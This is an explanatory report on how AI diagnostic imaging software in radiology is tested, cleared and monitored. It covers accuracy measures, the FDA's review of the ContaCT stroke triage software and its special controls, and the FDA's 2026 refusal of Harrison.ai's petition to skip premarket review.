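# Safety and Assurance Requirements for AI Diagnostic Imaging Systems in Clinics

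## How imaging AI is used in clinics and who oversees it

Imaging AI is software that uses a trained model to analyse medical images for a clinical purpose. It works on X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and mammograms. Some products mark a suspicious spot or estimate how likely it is to be cancer. Others measure an organ or move an urgent scan to the front of a radiologist's queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first computer-aided product for medical images, ImageChecker, in 1998 (Samala, Drukker and colleagues, 2024, *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*). ImageChecker searched mammograms for masses and tiny calcium deposits. Early software relied on features that engineers defined by hand, such as the shape or texture of a lesion. Modern products mostly use deep learning, in which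 the model learns its own features from large collections of images.

A wrong output can delay treatment or send a healthy person for a biopsy, so the law treats most imaging AI as a medical device. The maker needs permission to sell it and still has duties after it goes on sale. Regulators' rules cover evidence of accuracy, protection against tampering and reporting of failures. Radiologists' professional bodies add standards for the hospitals and clinics that use the software.

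### The path of a scan

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, a technologist may take a CT scan of the head. The scanner produces several series, which are sets of images made with different settings. If the patient moves or the technologist picks the wrong settings, the images may be poor. A radiologist will usually notice, but a model will usually return a score anyway unless its maker has built in a quality check. Some models also react to changes that no radiologist would confuse with disease. At a workshop of the US National Academies in April 2026, Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, cited research in which knee arthritis software already on the market changed its predictions when the researchers flipped the X-ray from left to right.

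The scanner sends the series of images to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and distributes a hospital's images. The images travel in a standard format called DICOM. Each DICOM file holds a picture and a header, a block of labelled fields giving the patient's identity, the body part, the scanner and its settings. Other software uses the header to select which model to run, so a wrong header can send the wrong images to the model or attach a correct result to the wrong patient. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* describes inconsistent headers as a recurring problem, because manufacturers and hospitals apply the standard differently.

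A study may also lack the images that a model needs. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened at the Montreal Heart Institute. PACS-AI is open-source software, installed at six Canadian hospitals, that checks the PACS for new studies about once a minute and passes the suitable ones to AI models. Over about six weeks at the institute, three models that read angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) received 607 jobs, and 92 failed, all because the study contained no series of the kind the model needed. The platform rejected those jobs and displayed the reason. A header that is wrong but plausible is more dangerous, because the job then runs. Clinicians at the institute rated 140 results negatively, 19 of them because of a wrong series or the wrong side of the body.

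A server, either in the hospital or in a commercial cloud, then runs the model. The model may not be the one the maker tested, because someone altered it on purpose or made an ordinary mistake. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the models waiting to join their platform, they found several with missing files and one whose information sheet named the wrong type of scan. The hardware can also fail. A memory error may change one of the model's millions of numbers, and the program can still finish and return a score in the usual format. A wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm is called a silent failure.

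The server sends its result back as an alert, a mark on the image or a line of text. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a setup in which the marks return to the PACS, where the radiologist checks them, and the measurements go to the reporting software, where a dictation command inserts them into the draft report. The display is another weak point because, as *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes, PACS viewers do not all support the standard formats for AI results. A mark visible at one hospital may therefore not appear at another.

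Finally, the radiologist who reads the scan may misread the AI's output. The absence of an alert can look like a clean result even when the software never ran or looks for only one disease. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's decision over a human one. They expect it to be worse when the radiologist is tired or the department is short-staffed. In a mammography experiment that Gichoya cited, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

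### Detection, diagnosis and triage

US regulators sort much of this software by the kind of output it gives the radiologist. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks areas that may be abnormal, and the radiologist judges what they are. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports on a recent example, DeepHealth's software for detecting and locating suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

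Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding. For example, it may estimate the chance that a breast mass outlined by a radiologist is cancer. Some products both detect and characterise findings.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) changes the order in which radiologists read scans. If the software detects a possible clot in the lung arteries, it sends an alert or moves the scan up the queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the benefit depends on how long scans would otherwise wait. *Medical Imaging*, Flanders's slides for the same National Academies workshop, summarises a 2023 study of triage for lung clots. Radiologists in the study became neither more accurate nor faster at reading, but patients with clots waited about five minutes less.

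### What the accuracy figures mean

Testers compare the software's results with a reference standard, which is the accepted answer for each case, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the disease that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without the disease that it does not flag.

Most models produce a score, and the operating point is the threshold above which the software reports a finding. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives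 1. One of the Montreal models, which estimates from an angiogram how well the heart pumps, reached an AUROC of 0.90 for clearly weakened hearts in a trial with 207 patients. A clinic also needs to know the error rates at the threshold it uses, because those are the errors that affect its patients.

Radiologists looking at an alert want to know something else: how likely is it that this patient has the disease? That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are truly free of the disease. Both depend on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people scanned. The positive value is

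PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 scans in two different clinics.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 16% |
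| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The software is the same in both columns, but five out of six alerts in the second clinic are false. Radiologists there may reasonably start to ignore its alerts.

Sensitivity also differs between patients, which a single figure does not show. Flanders reports that a product for detecting bleeding in the brain had 82.2% sensitivity, 97.6% specificity and 96.6% accuracy (the share of all scans classified correctly) in routine use. Sensitivity was 95.0% for bleeds larger than 10 millimetres, 74.8% for smaller ones and only 45.5% for subacute bleeds, which are some days old. At a hospital that sees many small or older bleeds, the product would have lower sensitivity than the overall figure suggests. Accuracy is the least informative of the three overall figures. Together they imply that between 6% and 7% of the scans showed a bleed, so software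 that never flagged one would have been about 93% accurate.

### Reliability, robustness, security and failure detection

These measures describe performance on one set of scans at one time. Assurance, the work of justifying trust in a system, has to cover more, with separate evidence for each of four properties.

A system is reliable if, under the conditions its maker expects, it runs when it should and performs on suitable scans as well as its label states. It is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients. A reliable system may not be robust. Flanders reports that a commercial brain-bleed detector's performance dropped rapidly once its use expanded to other hospitals, and that the investigation was still pending.

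Security is the ability to withstand deliberate interference. An attacker may choose the one change that does the most harm, so good results on thousands of ordinary scans are weak evidence of security. Failure detection means that someone learns when the system has gone wrong. For the brain-bleed detector, a home-built monitoring tool revealed the drop.

Asking users is a cheaper but weaker way to detect failures. Clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated 14.9% of the reports they received over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues caution against treating the 78.1% as an accuracy rate, because clinicians look more often at results that are flagged or that conflict with their own view. The ratings also would not reveal a missed disease that nobody suspected.

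### Who answers for what

The maker decides what the product is for and on which patients and scanners it should work. It trains the model and tests it alone against the reference standard (a standalone test), then often runs a reader study, which compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the software. The test scans should come from different patients than the training scans, and preferably from different hospitals, because otherwise the results will overstate the model's accuracy. The maker also writes the instructions and warnings, and after the sale it must handle complaints, faults and security flaws.

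The regulator decides whether that evidence is enough for the product to go on sale. In the United States, the FDA has three routes to market, which depend on the device's risk and on what is already sold. Most imaging AI falls in the middle risk class and takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. De Novo is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also sets requirements for that type of device, called special controls, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices and requires the maker to demonstrate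 safety and effectiveness directly, often with clinical trials. The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one only under premarket approval; "authorise" covers all three routes.

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for most devices. The EU AI Act adds duties specific to AI.

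The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,230 of them, or 76%, in radiology. Across all specialties, 1,553 devices were authorised through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

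These totals are approximate. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive, since it finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) notes that the list counts authorisations rather than distinct products, so a new version with its own authorisation is counted again. It also reports that radiology's share of new authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

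Authorisation is weak evidence that patients end up better off. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device on the US market in December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Such a search will miss trials that do not name the product, but probably too few to change the conclusion. The 510(k) route does not generally require such evidence, so its absence does not suggest that manufacturers broke a rule.

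That leaves much to the clinic, which chooses the product, connects it to the scanners and the PACS, trains the staff and decides what happens after an alert. Brady and colleagues want clinics to check accuracy on their own patients before use and to keep monitoring for drift, a change over time that alters the model's performance. Samala and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, warn that a system can pass every conventional test and still not be ready for clinical use, and they call for further testing when a hospital takes delivery. Doctors have traditionally been liable for care that falls below the accepted standard. Where AI contributed, the five societies expect that the developer and the hospital may also be liable. A hospital that runs open-source models on its own servers has the same duties. At the PACS-AI sites, Kadoury and colleagues found that running the system day to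 day was harder than working on the models, partly because every hospital needed its own connection to its PACS and network.

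## Stroke triage software: what a US clearance tests

ContaCT, now called Viz LVO, is stroke triage software made by the US company Viz.ai. It searches for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can often remove such a clot with a catheter or dissolve it with a drug, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts. Viz.ai applied to the FDA through the De Novo route on 29 September 2017. The FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018, which created a new device type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". Later triage products can take the 510(k) route with ContaCT as a predicate.

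### How ContaCT works

The details come from the FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. A patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram, a scan taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. The hospital's system sends a copy to ContaCT's server. The software first rejects scans that are incomplete, technically poor or spoiled by metal such as an aneurysm clip. It then removes the skull from the image, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than 60 millimetres, ContaCT alerts a neurovascular specialist by phone.

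The specialist can preview a compressed copy of the scan, but must open the full images on a diagnostic viewer before making decisions about care. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the original scan as usual. ContaCT does not mark the image or remove scans from the radiologist's queue.

The FDA's safety case depended on this parallel arrangement. If ContaCT misses an occlusion, the radiologist should still find it, so the FDA judged that the patient would be no worse off than under standard care. A false alarm takes a little of the specialist's time. The FDA therefore saw no major risks.

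### The accuracy test

Viz.ai tested the software on 300 past CT angiograms from two US clinical sites. About half the scans showed an occlusion. All the patients were older than 22 and had been assessed for stroke. Viz.ai could exclude scans with missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres, metal in the brain, no visible dye or an incomplete skull. Neuroradiologists reviewed every scan to set the reference standard. When they disagreed, an additional neuroradiologist reviewed the scan and the majority opinion was used.

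| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 81.2% to 92.5% |
| Specificity | 89.6% | 83.7% to 93.9% |
| AUROC | 0.91 | not given |
| Mean time to alert a specialist, usual care | 58.72 minutes | 46.21 to 71.23 |
| Mean time to alert a specialist, ContaCT | 7.32 minutes | 5.51 to 9.13 |

In round numbers, ContaCT missed 18 of 150 occlusions and raised 16 false alarms on 150 scans without one. Both accuracy results beat goals that Viz.ai set in advance, but the FDA blacked out the goals in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

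The test set's high share of occlusions and its exclusions make the results look better than a hospital should expect. Half the scans showed an occlusion, so about 89% of the alerts were correct. If only one scan in ten showed an occlusion, about 48% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. If ContaCT rejected the scans of 5% of patients with an occlusion, and those patients were counted, it would flag about 83% of all patients with an occlusion, not 88%.

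The comparison of notification times used far fewer patients. Radiologists had recorded when they alerted a specialist in only 85 of the 300 cases, and 44 of those were occlusions that ContaCT had also flagged. In 42 of the 44, ContaCT's alert came first. The difference ranged from 12.7 minutes slower to 206.4 minutes faster, with a mean of 51.40 minutes in ContaCT's favour. (The printed confidence interval for that mean, 36.32 to 58.72 minutes, may contain a misprint, since it is lopsided and its upper end equals the mean for usual care.)

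The comparison excluded occlusions that ContaCT missed. The FDA acknowledged a possible bias but considered the difference too large for bias to explain. That seems reasonable for the time to an alert, but the FDA inferred the benefit to patients from earlier research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. An alert that arrives 51 minutes sooner helps only if the specialist looks at it and the hospital can act on it.

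### What 150 diseased scans can show

A confidence interval expresses how much a result could vary by chance with a different sample of similar patients. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* scans with the disease, a common approximation is

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 90% sensitivity on 150 diseased scans, the square root is about 0.0245 and the margin about 4.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 85% to 95%. The exact Clopper-Pearson method, which Viz.ai used, gives about 84% to 94%. Only scans with the disease count towards *n*, so adding a thousand healthy scans would narrow the interval for specificity but not the one for sensitivity.

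Halving the margin of error takes four times as many scans. With 600 diseased scans, the interval is about 88% to 92%. If one scan in ten shows the disease, a maker would need about 6,000 consecutive scans to find those 600, which is why makers usually add diseased cases to their test sets.

Small samples also make it hard to compare products. Suppose a rival to ContaCT, with ContaCT as its predicate, has a true sensitivity of 85%. In roughly one test in six, it would score 88% or more on 150 occlusions and so appear to match ContaCT. Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. If 30 of the 150 diseased scans came from one make of scanner and the software caught 27 of them, the exact interval for sensitivity on that make would be 73% to 98%.

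The interval also accounts only for chance variation. Scans from one hospital share its scanners, settings and local patients, so a test at two sites may give a narrow interval around a figure that is wrong for a third site.

### The special controls for triage software

The special controls that came with ContaCT's authorisation now apply to every product of its type. They stand in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 892.2080, which the agency published in the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The FDA identified five risks:

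- The software fails to prioritise a scan that shows disease.
- Its alerts push other patients' scans down the queue.
- Staff use it on the wrong patients or on incompatible scans.
- It breaks down and gives late, missing or wrong results.
- Clinicians use its output to make a diagnosis.

The FDA listed the same two groups of controls, testing and labelling, for all five risks, so the pairing in the right-hand column below is inferred from the wording of each control.

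| What the maker must provide | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| **Design and testing** | |
| A description of the algorithms, their inputs and outputs, their effect on care and their limitations | Reviewers approving software whose workings and limits they do not know |
| Test protocols and datasets specified in advance | A maker picking the most flattering measure after seeing the results |
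| Results showing effective triage, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of image | Accurate software that saves no time, or a good average that hides a weak group |
| Standalone test protocols and results | Skilled readers masking the software's own errors |
| Software documentation, such as a hazard analysis and tests with pass/fail criteria | Breakdowns, delays and missing results |
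| **Labelling** | |
| The intended patients | Use on groups the maker did not test, such as children |
| The intended users and their training | Staff treating an alert as a diagnosis |
| Warnings, including situations in which the software may fail | Trust in results from poor images |
| Compatible scanners, scanning protocols and image requirements | Results from unsuitable scans |
| Operating instructions | Mistakes in everyday use |
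| A detailed test summary with confidence intervals and subgroup results | Buyers relying on one headline figure |

The controls set no minimum sensitivity. They do not specify tests with corrupted memory or deliberate attacks, and they do not require the maker to measure accuracy after the sale. Other rules cover some of this. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that all devices are subject to general controls such as quality management and adverse-event reporting. Viz.ai also gave the FDA a cybersecurity hazard analysis under separate guidance from 2014.

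The subgroup requirement may be the most useful to a clinic because it covers performance on particular kinds of patient and scanner. The published results for ContaCT are not broken down this way.

### When a standalone test is enough

Viz.ai did not run a reader study, reasoning that ContaCT produces no diagnostic output beyond the notification. If the alert affects only how soon a specialist sees the scan, the relevant questions are whether the software alerts on the right patients and whether it does so sooner. A standalone test and a comparison of times can answer both.

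Diagnostic software needs different evidence. Under section 892.2060 of the same title, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinician makes the diagnosis using information from the software. The maker must therefore show that readers perform better with the software. Standalone accuracy is not enough to show this, because a radiologist may ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice.

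The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case study. Typically, every radiologist reads every scan twice, once with the software and once without, so a study with 15 readers and 240 scans needs 7,200 readings. The two sessions are several weeks apart so that readers forget the scans, and half the readers start with the software so that practice does not favour either condition. Readers do not know the reference standard. The main result is often the average change in AUROC, reported with changes in sensitivity and specificity.

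The analysis has to allow for two kinds of chance, because other radiologists or other scans might have given a different result. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the average change is

variance ≈ V(readers) / R + V(cases) / C + V(rest) / (R × C),

where R is the number of readers and C the number of scans. V(readers) expresses how much the software's benefit differs from one radiologist to another, V(cases) how much it differs between scans, and V(rest) the remaining variation. Adding scans shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first untouched. A study with five readers may therefore be imprecise however many scans they read.

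Even a good reader study takes place outside normal care. The participants know that their answers will not affect a patient, and they usually see far more disease than in their daily work. A prospective study, which follows the software's use on new patients, comes closer to practice. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute arranged these designs by rigour in a September 2025 paper. According to Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, they found that software assisting radiologists is tested largely on past scans, while prospective studies have become standard in other specialties for devices that interpret images on their own. They would require prospective studies for autonomous radiology software too. They would also require reader studies for all software that uses AI to remove noise from images or reconstruct them, since standalone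 measurements do not fully capture whether the new image is good enough for a diagnosis.

### Misuse of stroke triage software

In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers dated 11 April, the FDA warned that misuse of triage software for large vessel occlusions could lead to a missed diagnosis, injury or death. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know what the software was for. The letter addressed this type of software as a whole, did not single out ContaCT, and gave no count of cases.

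The agency's main concern was that a scan with no alert may still show an occlusion, which the software cannot rule out. At ContaCT's measured sensitivity, about 12 of every 100 occlusions would produce no alert. Clinicians also need to know which arteries a product covers, because its maker may not have designed or tested it for every vessel in the brain. The maker's accuracy test would not count a blockage outside the covered arteries as a miss.

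This kind of failure undermines the argument for skipping a reader study. The FDA had accepted that a missed occlusion did no extra harm because the radiologist would read the scan as usual. That holds only if the lack of an alert does not influence anyone. If a doctor takes it as reassurance and puts off looking at the scan, the patient is worse off than without the software, even if its sensitivity and specificity match the maker's measurements.

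The FDA had foreseen the risk in 2018, when it listed diagnostic use among the five dangers and relied on testing and labelling to control it. ContaCT's labelling states that the product is for notification only. The FDA's 2022 letter suggests that such statements do not reach or persuade every user. In the letter, the FDA also acknowledges that performance in practice may not match the premarket data. A more direct test would be to observe what clinicians do with unflagged scans, including some that the software wrongly failed to flag, but the triage controls do not require this.

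### The FDA's draft advice on validation

The FDA has been preparing broader guidance for makers of all AI-enabled devices. It issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on 7 January 2025 and took comments until 7 April. The agency's fiscal 2026 agenda put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

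The draft guidance would not be binding even if the FDA finalised it. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The draft covers the product's whole life, from data management and validation to monitoring and cybersecurity, including threats specific to AI. It builds on earlier FDA work, notably the good machine learning practice principles that the agency published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Four recommendations on validation recur in these documents.

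The test data should be independent of the training data, but that independence is easy to lose over time. Each time developers adjust the model in response to test results, they fit it a little more closely to the test scans. To prevent this, a maker can sequester the test set, which means keeping it away from the developers until the model is final.

Testing at separate hospitals matters because a model may have learned one hospital's scanner settings or way of labelling images, which would inflate its score in a test at the same hospital. Carey reports that Diab and Lotter, who have developed FDA-cleared devices, say the agency expects data from several clinical sites that had no part in training, with patients representative of the intended population.

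Makers should also test performance in subgroups. In the draft, the FDA seeks evidence on whether a device benefits people of different race, ethnicity, sex and age to a similar degree. For imaging software, the subgroups also include scanner make and scan settings. As the intervals above show, a test set large enough to estimate overall performance may be too small to estimate it for any subgroup.

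Finally, users should learn the software's limitations, which for stroke triage would include the arteries it does not cover, the scans it rejects and the groups for which the maker has little data.

The FDA notes in the draft that an AI-enabled device can use the 510(k) route with a predicate that has no AI, if it meets the usual conditions for substantial equivalence. The quality of the new device's own tests then matters more, because the predicate's record may provide little evidence of how a trained model fails.

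### The dispute over the evidence

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 531 were radiology devices.

| Missing from the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
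| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 386 | 55.9% |
| Number of study sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Demographic characteristics | 660 | 95.5% |

Only 24.0% of the summaries reported sensitivity and 22.0% specificity. Among those that gave a sample size, the median was 300, the same as ContaCT's. The share of devices with an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% for those authorised before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Lin and colleagues concluded that reporting was inadequate and called for dedicated regulatory pathways and stronger surveillance after sale.

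The low reporting rates for sensitivity and specificity need careful interpretation because the sample included whole scanners, heart monitors and treatment-planning software, for which those measures may not make sense. This does not justify the missing sample sizes.

Diab and Lotter argue that a sparse public summary is not evidence of a weak study. They distinguish rigour, the quality of the validation, from transparency, the public's access to it. The FDA reviews a much larger file than it publishes. Carey quotes them as suspecting that nearly all AI software for measuring organs or lesions was tested on clinical data, even where the summary mentions no such tests. They also argue that the FDA's flexible approach has produced different standards, many of them unwritten, for different uses, so an outsider may not know which test to expect. Disclosure is even more limited when a maker modifies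 a product and obtains a new 510(k) clearance.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves the main question open. Lin and colleagues counted what the summaries contain, which cannot establish that makers skipped the tests. Diab and Lotter rely partly on their experience as developers, which outsiders cannot check against the confidential files. ContaCT's De Novo summary gives the design, exclusions and confidence intervals, but withholds the performance goals and omits the size of the training set.

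Diab and Lotter recommend a mandatory checklist for 510(k) summaries and a database of validation results run by a third party. They also want the FDA to stop allowing makers of AI measurement software to rely on tests without clinical data, an option that remains in its guidance on quantitative imaging. These proposals depend on the FDA continuing to review each product before sale. That review would end for several types of radiology software if the FDA granted a 2026 petition.

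While the dispute continues, a clinic buying triage software can ask the maker for the labelling and check whether the software was tested with the clinic's make of scanner and on patients like its own. The special controls require the labelling to include a detailed test summary, with confidence intervals and results by relevant subgroup, even if the FDA's public summary leaves them out.

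## The 2026 petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of software for chest X-rays and CT scans of the brain, asked the FDA to let established manufacturers sell new detection, diagnosis and triage software without a 510(k) submission. It proposed monitoring after the sale to make up for the missing review. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and pointed manufacturers to a narrower tool, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the agency authorises a list of future updates together with the device.

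### What Harrison.ai asked for

The FDA may exempt a type of moderate-risk device from the 510(k) requirement if it finds the review unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Anyone with an interest can petition for an exemption. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), which opened the petition to comment, gives the timetable. The agency must take comments for 60 days, and if it does not respond within 180 days of receiving a petition, the petition is legally considered granted.

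The consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai on 21 October 2025, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the date as 22 October. The FDA published its notice on 29 December and took comments until 27 February 2026. It refused the petition less than three weeks before the 180-day period ended.

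The petition covered four device types, each with its own section in title 21. To skip premarket review, a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance of the right kind.

| Device type | Section | Product codes | Earlier clearance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis software for lesions suspicious of cancer (CADx) | 892.2060 | POK | Any CADx, CADe or combined product |
| Medical image analysers (CADe) | 892.2070 | MYN | Any CADx, CADe or combined product |
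| Triage and notification software (CADt) | 892.2080 | QAS, QFM | A triage product |
| Combined detection and diagnosis software (CADe/x) | 892.2090 | QBS, QDQ | Any CADx, CADe or combined product |

According to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, these product codes account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

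An earlier clearance was only one of the petition's conditions. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 US physicians and medical physicists, lists the others in its comment. The manufacturer would have to write and carry out a post-market plan that included performance monitoring. Users would have to be able to export the AI's results and open the instructions inside the software. The manufacturer could supply the product only to sites that ran a training programme for it, and the training would have to identify which users were qualified to interpret the images without the AI.

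The existing special controls would also have stayed in force, so a manufacturer would still have had to test its software and write the required labelling. But the FDA would not have checked the test results before the product went on sale.

Harrison.ai complained that US radiologists get fewer and narrower tools than their colleagues abroad. Its later reply to the refusal, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, describes software that evaluates more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray at once. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings across chest X-rays and brain CT. Harrison.ai also estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. These figures describe product availability and use, and a longer list of findings does not by itself show that patients do better.

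The government had made a similar proposal in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It proposed to lift 510(k) review for broad classes of devices, including CT software for detecting lung disease. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the American College of Radiology opposed the plan. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the incoming administration dropped it.

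The new petition had to meet the FDA's usual tests for an exemption. The agency considers whether a device type has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, and whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established. If a change could make the device less safe, either users should be able to detect it readily before it does harm, or it should not materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. Changes should also be unlikely to move the device into another risk class.

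Harrison.ai's case comes down to three premises:

1. A manufacturer that has obtained one clearance has shown that it can develop and test this kind of software.
2. Radiologists will notice if a product goes wrong.
3. Monitoring after the sale can therefore replace the FDA's review.

### An earlier clearance as proof of competence

The FDA rejected the argument that clearance of one product shows a manufacturer is proficient enough to develop the next. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes from the agency's 16-page reply: "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop even the cleared device. For instance, a company can buy a cleared product from its developer. A clearance means only that the FDA found one device substantially equivalent to one predicate.

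The agency also argued that much of the necessary skill is specific to the task. A team that builds a detector for lung nodules has learned how radiologists look for nodules, which patients to include in the data and how to establish the correct answer for each scan. Little of that may help it build a detector for strokes. The FDA objected in particular to treating detection and diagnosis products as interchangeable, because the two tasks need different tests.

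Radiologists told the American College of Radiology they worried that a company could seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption, then use the exemption for a harder product. The college wanted any exemption to require earlier experience with a product similar to the new one. Under its proposal, a company with a cleared detector for chest X-rays would not qualify to sell a detector for chest CT without review, because flat and three-dimensional images require different data and models. A cleared detector for chest CT could qualify the company to sell one for abdominal CT. Clearance for a narrow, single-task model generally would not cover a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

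The FDA supported its view with figures from its own files. According to Carey, it looked at the products cleared under one CAD product code over several years and found that it had put every one of their submissions on hold, which stops the review until the manufacturer answers the agency's questions. The reasons in each case included deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing, although many of the manufacturers already had an authorised CAD product. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes the finding slightly differently, referring to all submissions filed, not just those that ended in clearance, and giving test deficiencies as the reason in most cases.

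On either version, an earlier authorisation did not guarantee that the FDA could accept a manufacturer's later submission as first filed. This seriously weakens the premise. But if every submission receives a hold, the figure cannot show whether experienced manufacturers made fewer or less serious mistakes than newcomers. It also doesn't show how many holds led to a safer product and how many only improved the paperwork. Harrison.ai sees the same statistic as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look.

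Data on what changed between the hold and the clearance would help to show whether the review was catching real problems. If manufacturers often had to withdraw a claim or fix a weak model, it was. Harrison.ai points out that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to its feedback. The company suspects that these changes deprive patients of useful tools, but the data might also show that the FDA was right to object.

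### Radiologists as a check on errors

Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily detect changes that could make CAD software unsafe, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. This wording closely follows the FDA's third test for an exemption.

The FDA answered that a patient's true condition is often unknown when the radiologist uses the output, so the radiologist cannot reliably tell a correct alarm from a false one. It gave the example of screening mammograms, where the image alone often cannot show whether a suspicious area marked by the software is cancer, and a biopsy may be necessary. By the time the condition is known, a wrong output may already have led to a misdiagnosis or an unnecessary procedure.

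A gradual decline is even harder to notice. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year and 50 of the women have cancer. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses ten cancers instead of five. The five extra misses are scattered among 10,000 scans, and the clinic learns of a miss only if the radiologist spots the cancer unaided or it is found later.

RSNA (2026) made the same point in its comment, warning of silent failures such as missed findings and delayed diagnoses. Even when radiologists notice an error, they may not report it. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that radiologists who disagree with the AI about one finding usually record their own opinion in the radiology report and rarely interrupt their work to file a report in the agency's adverse-event database.

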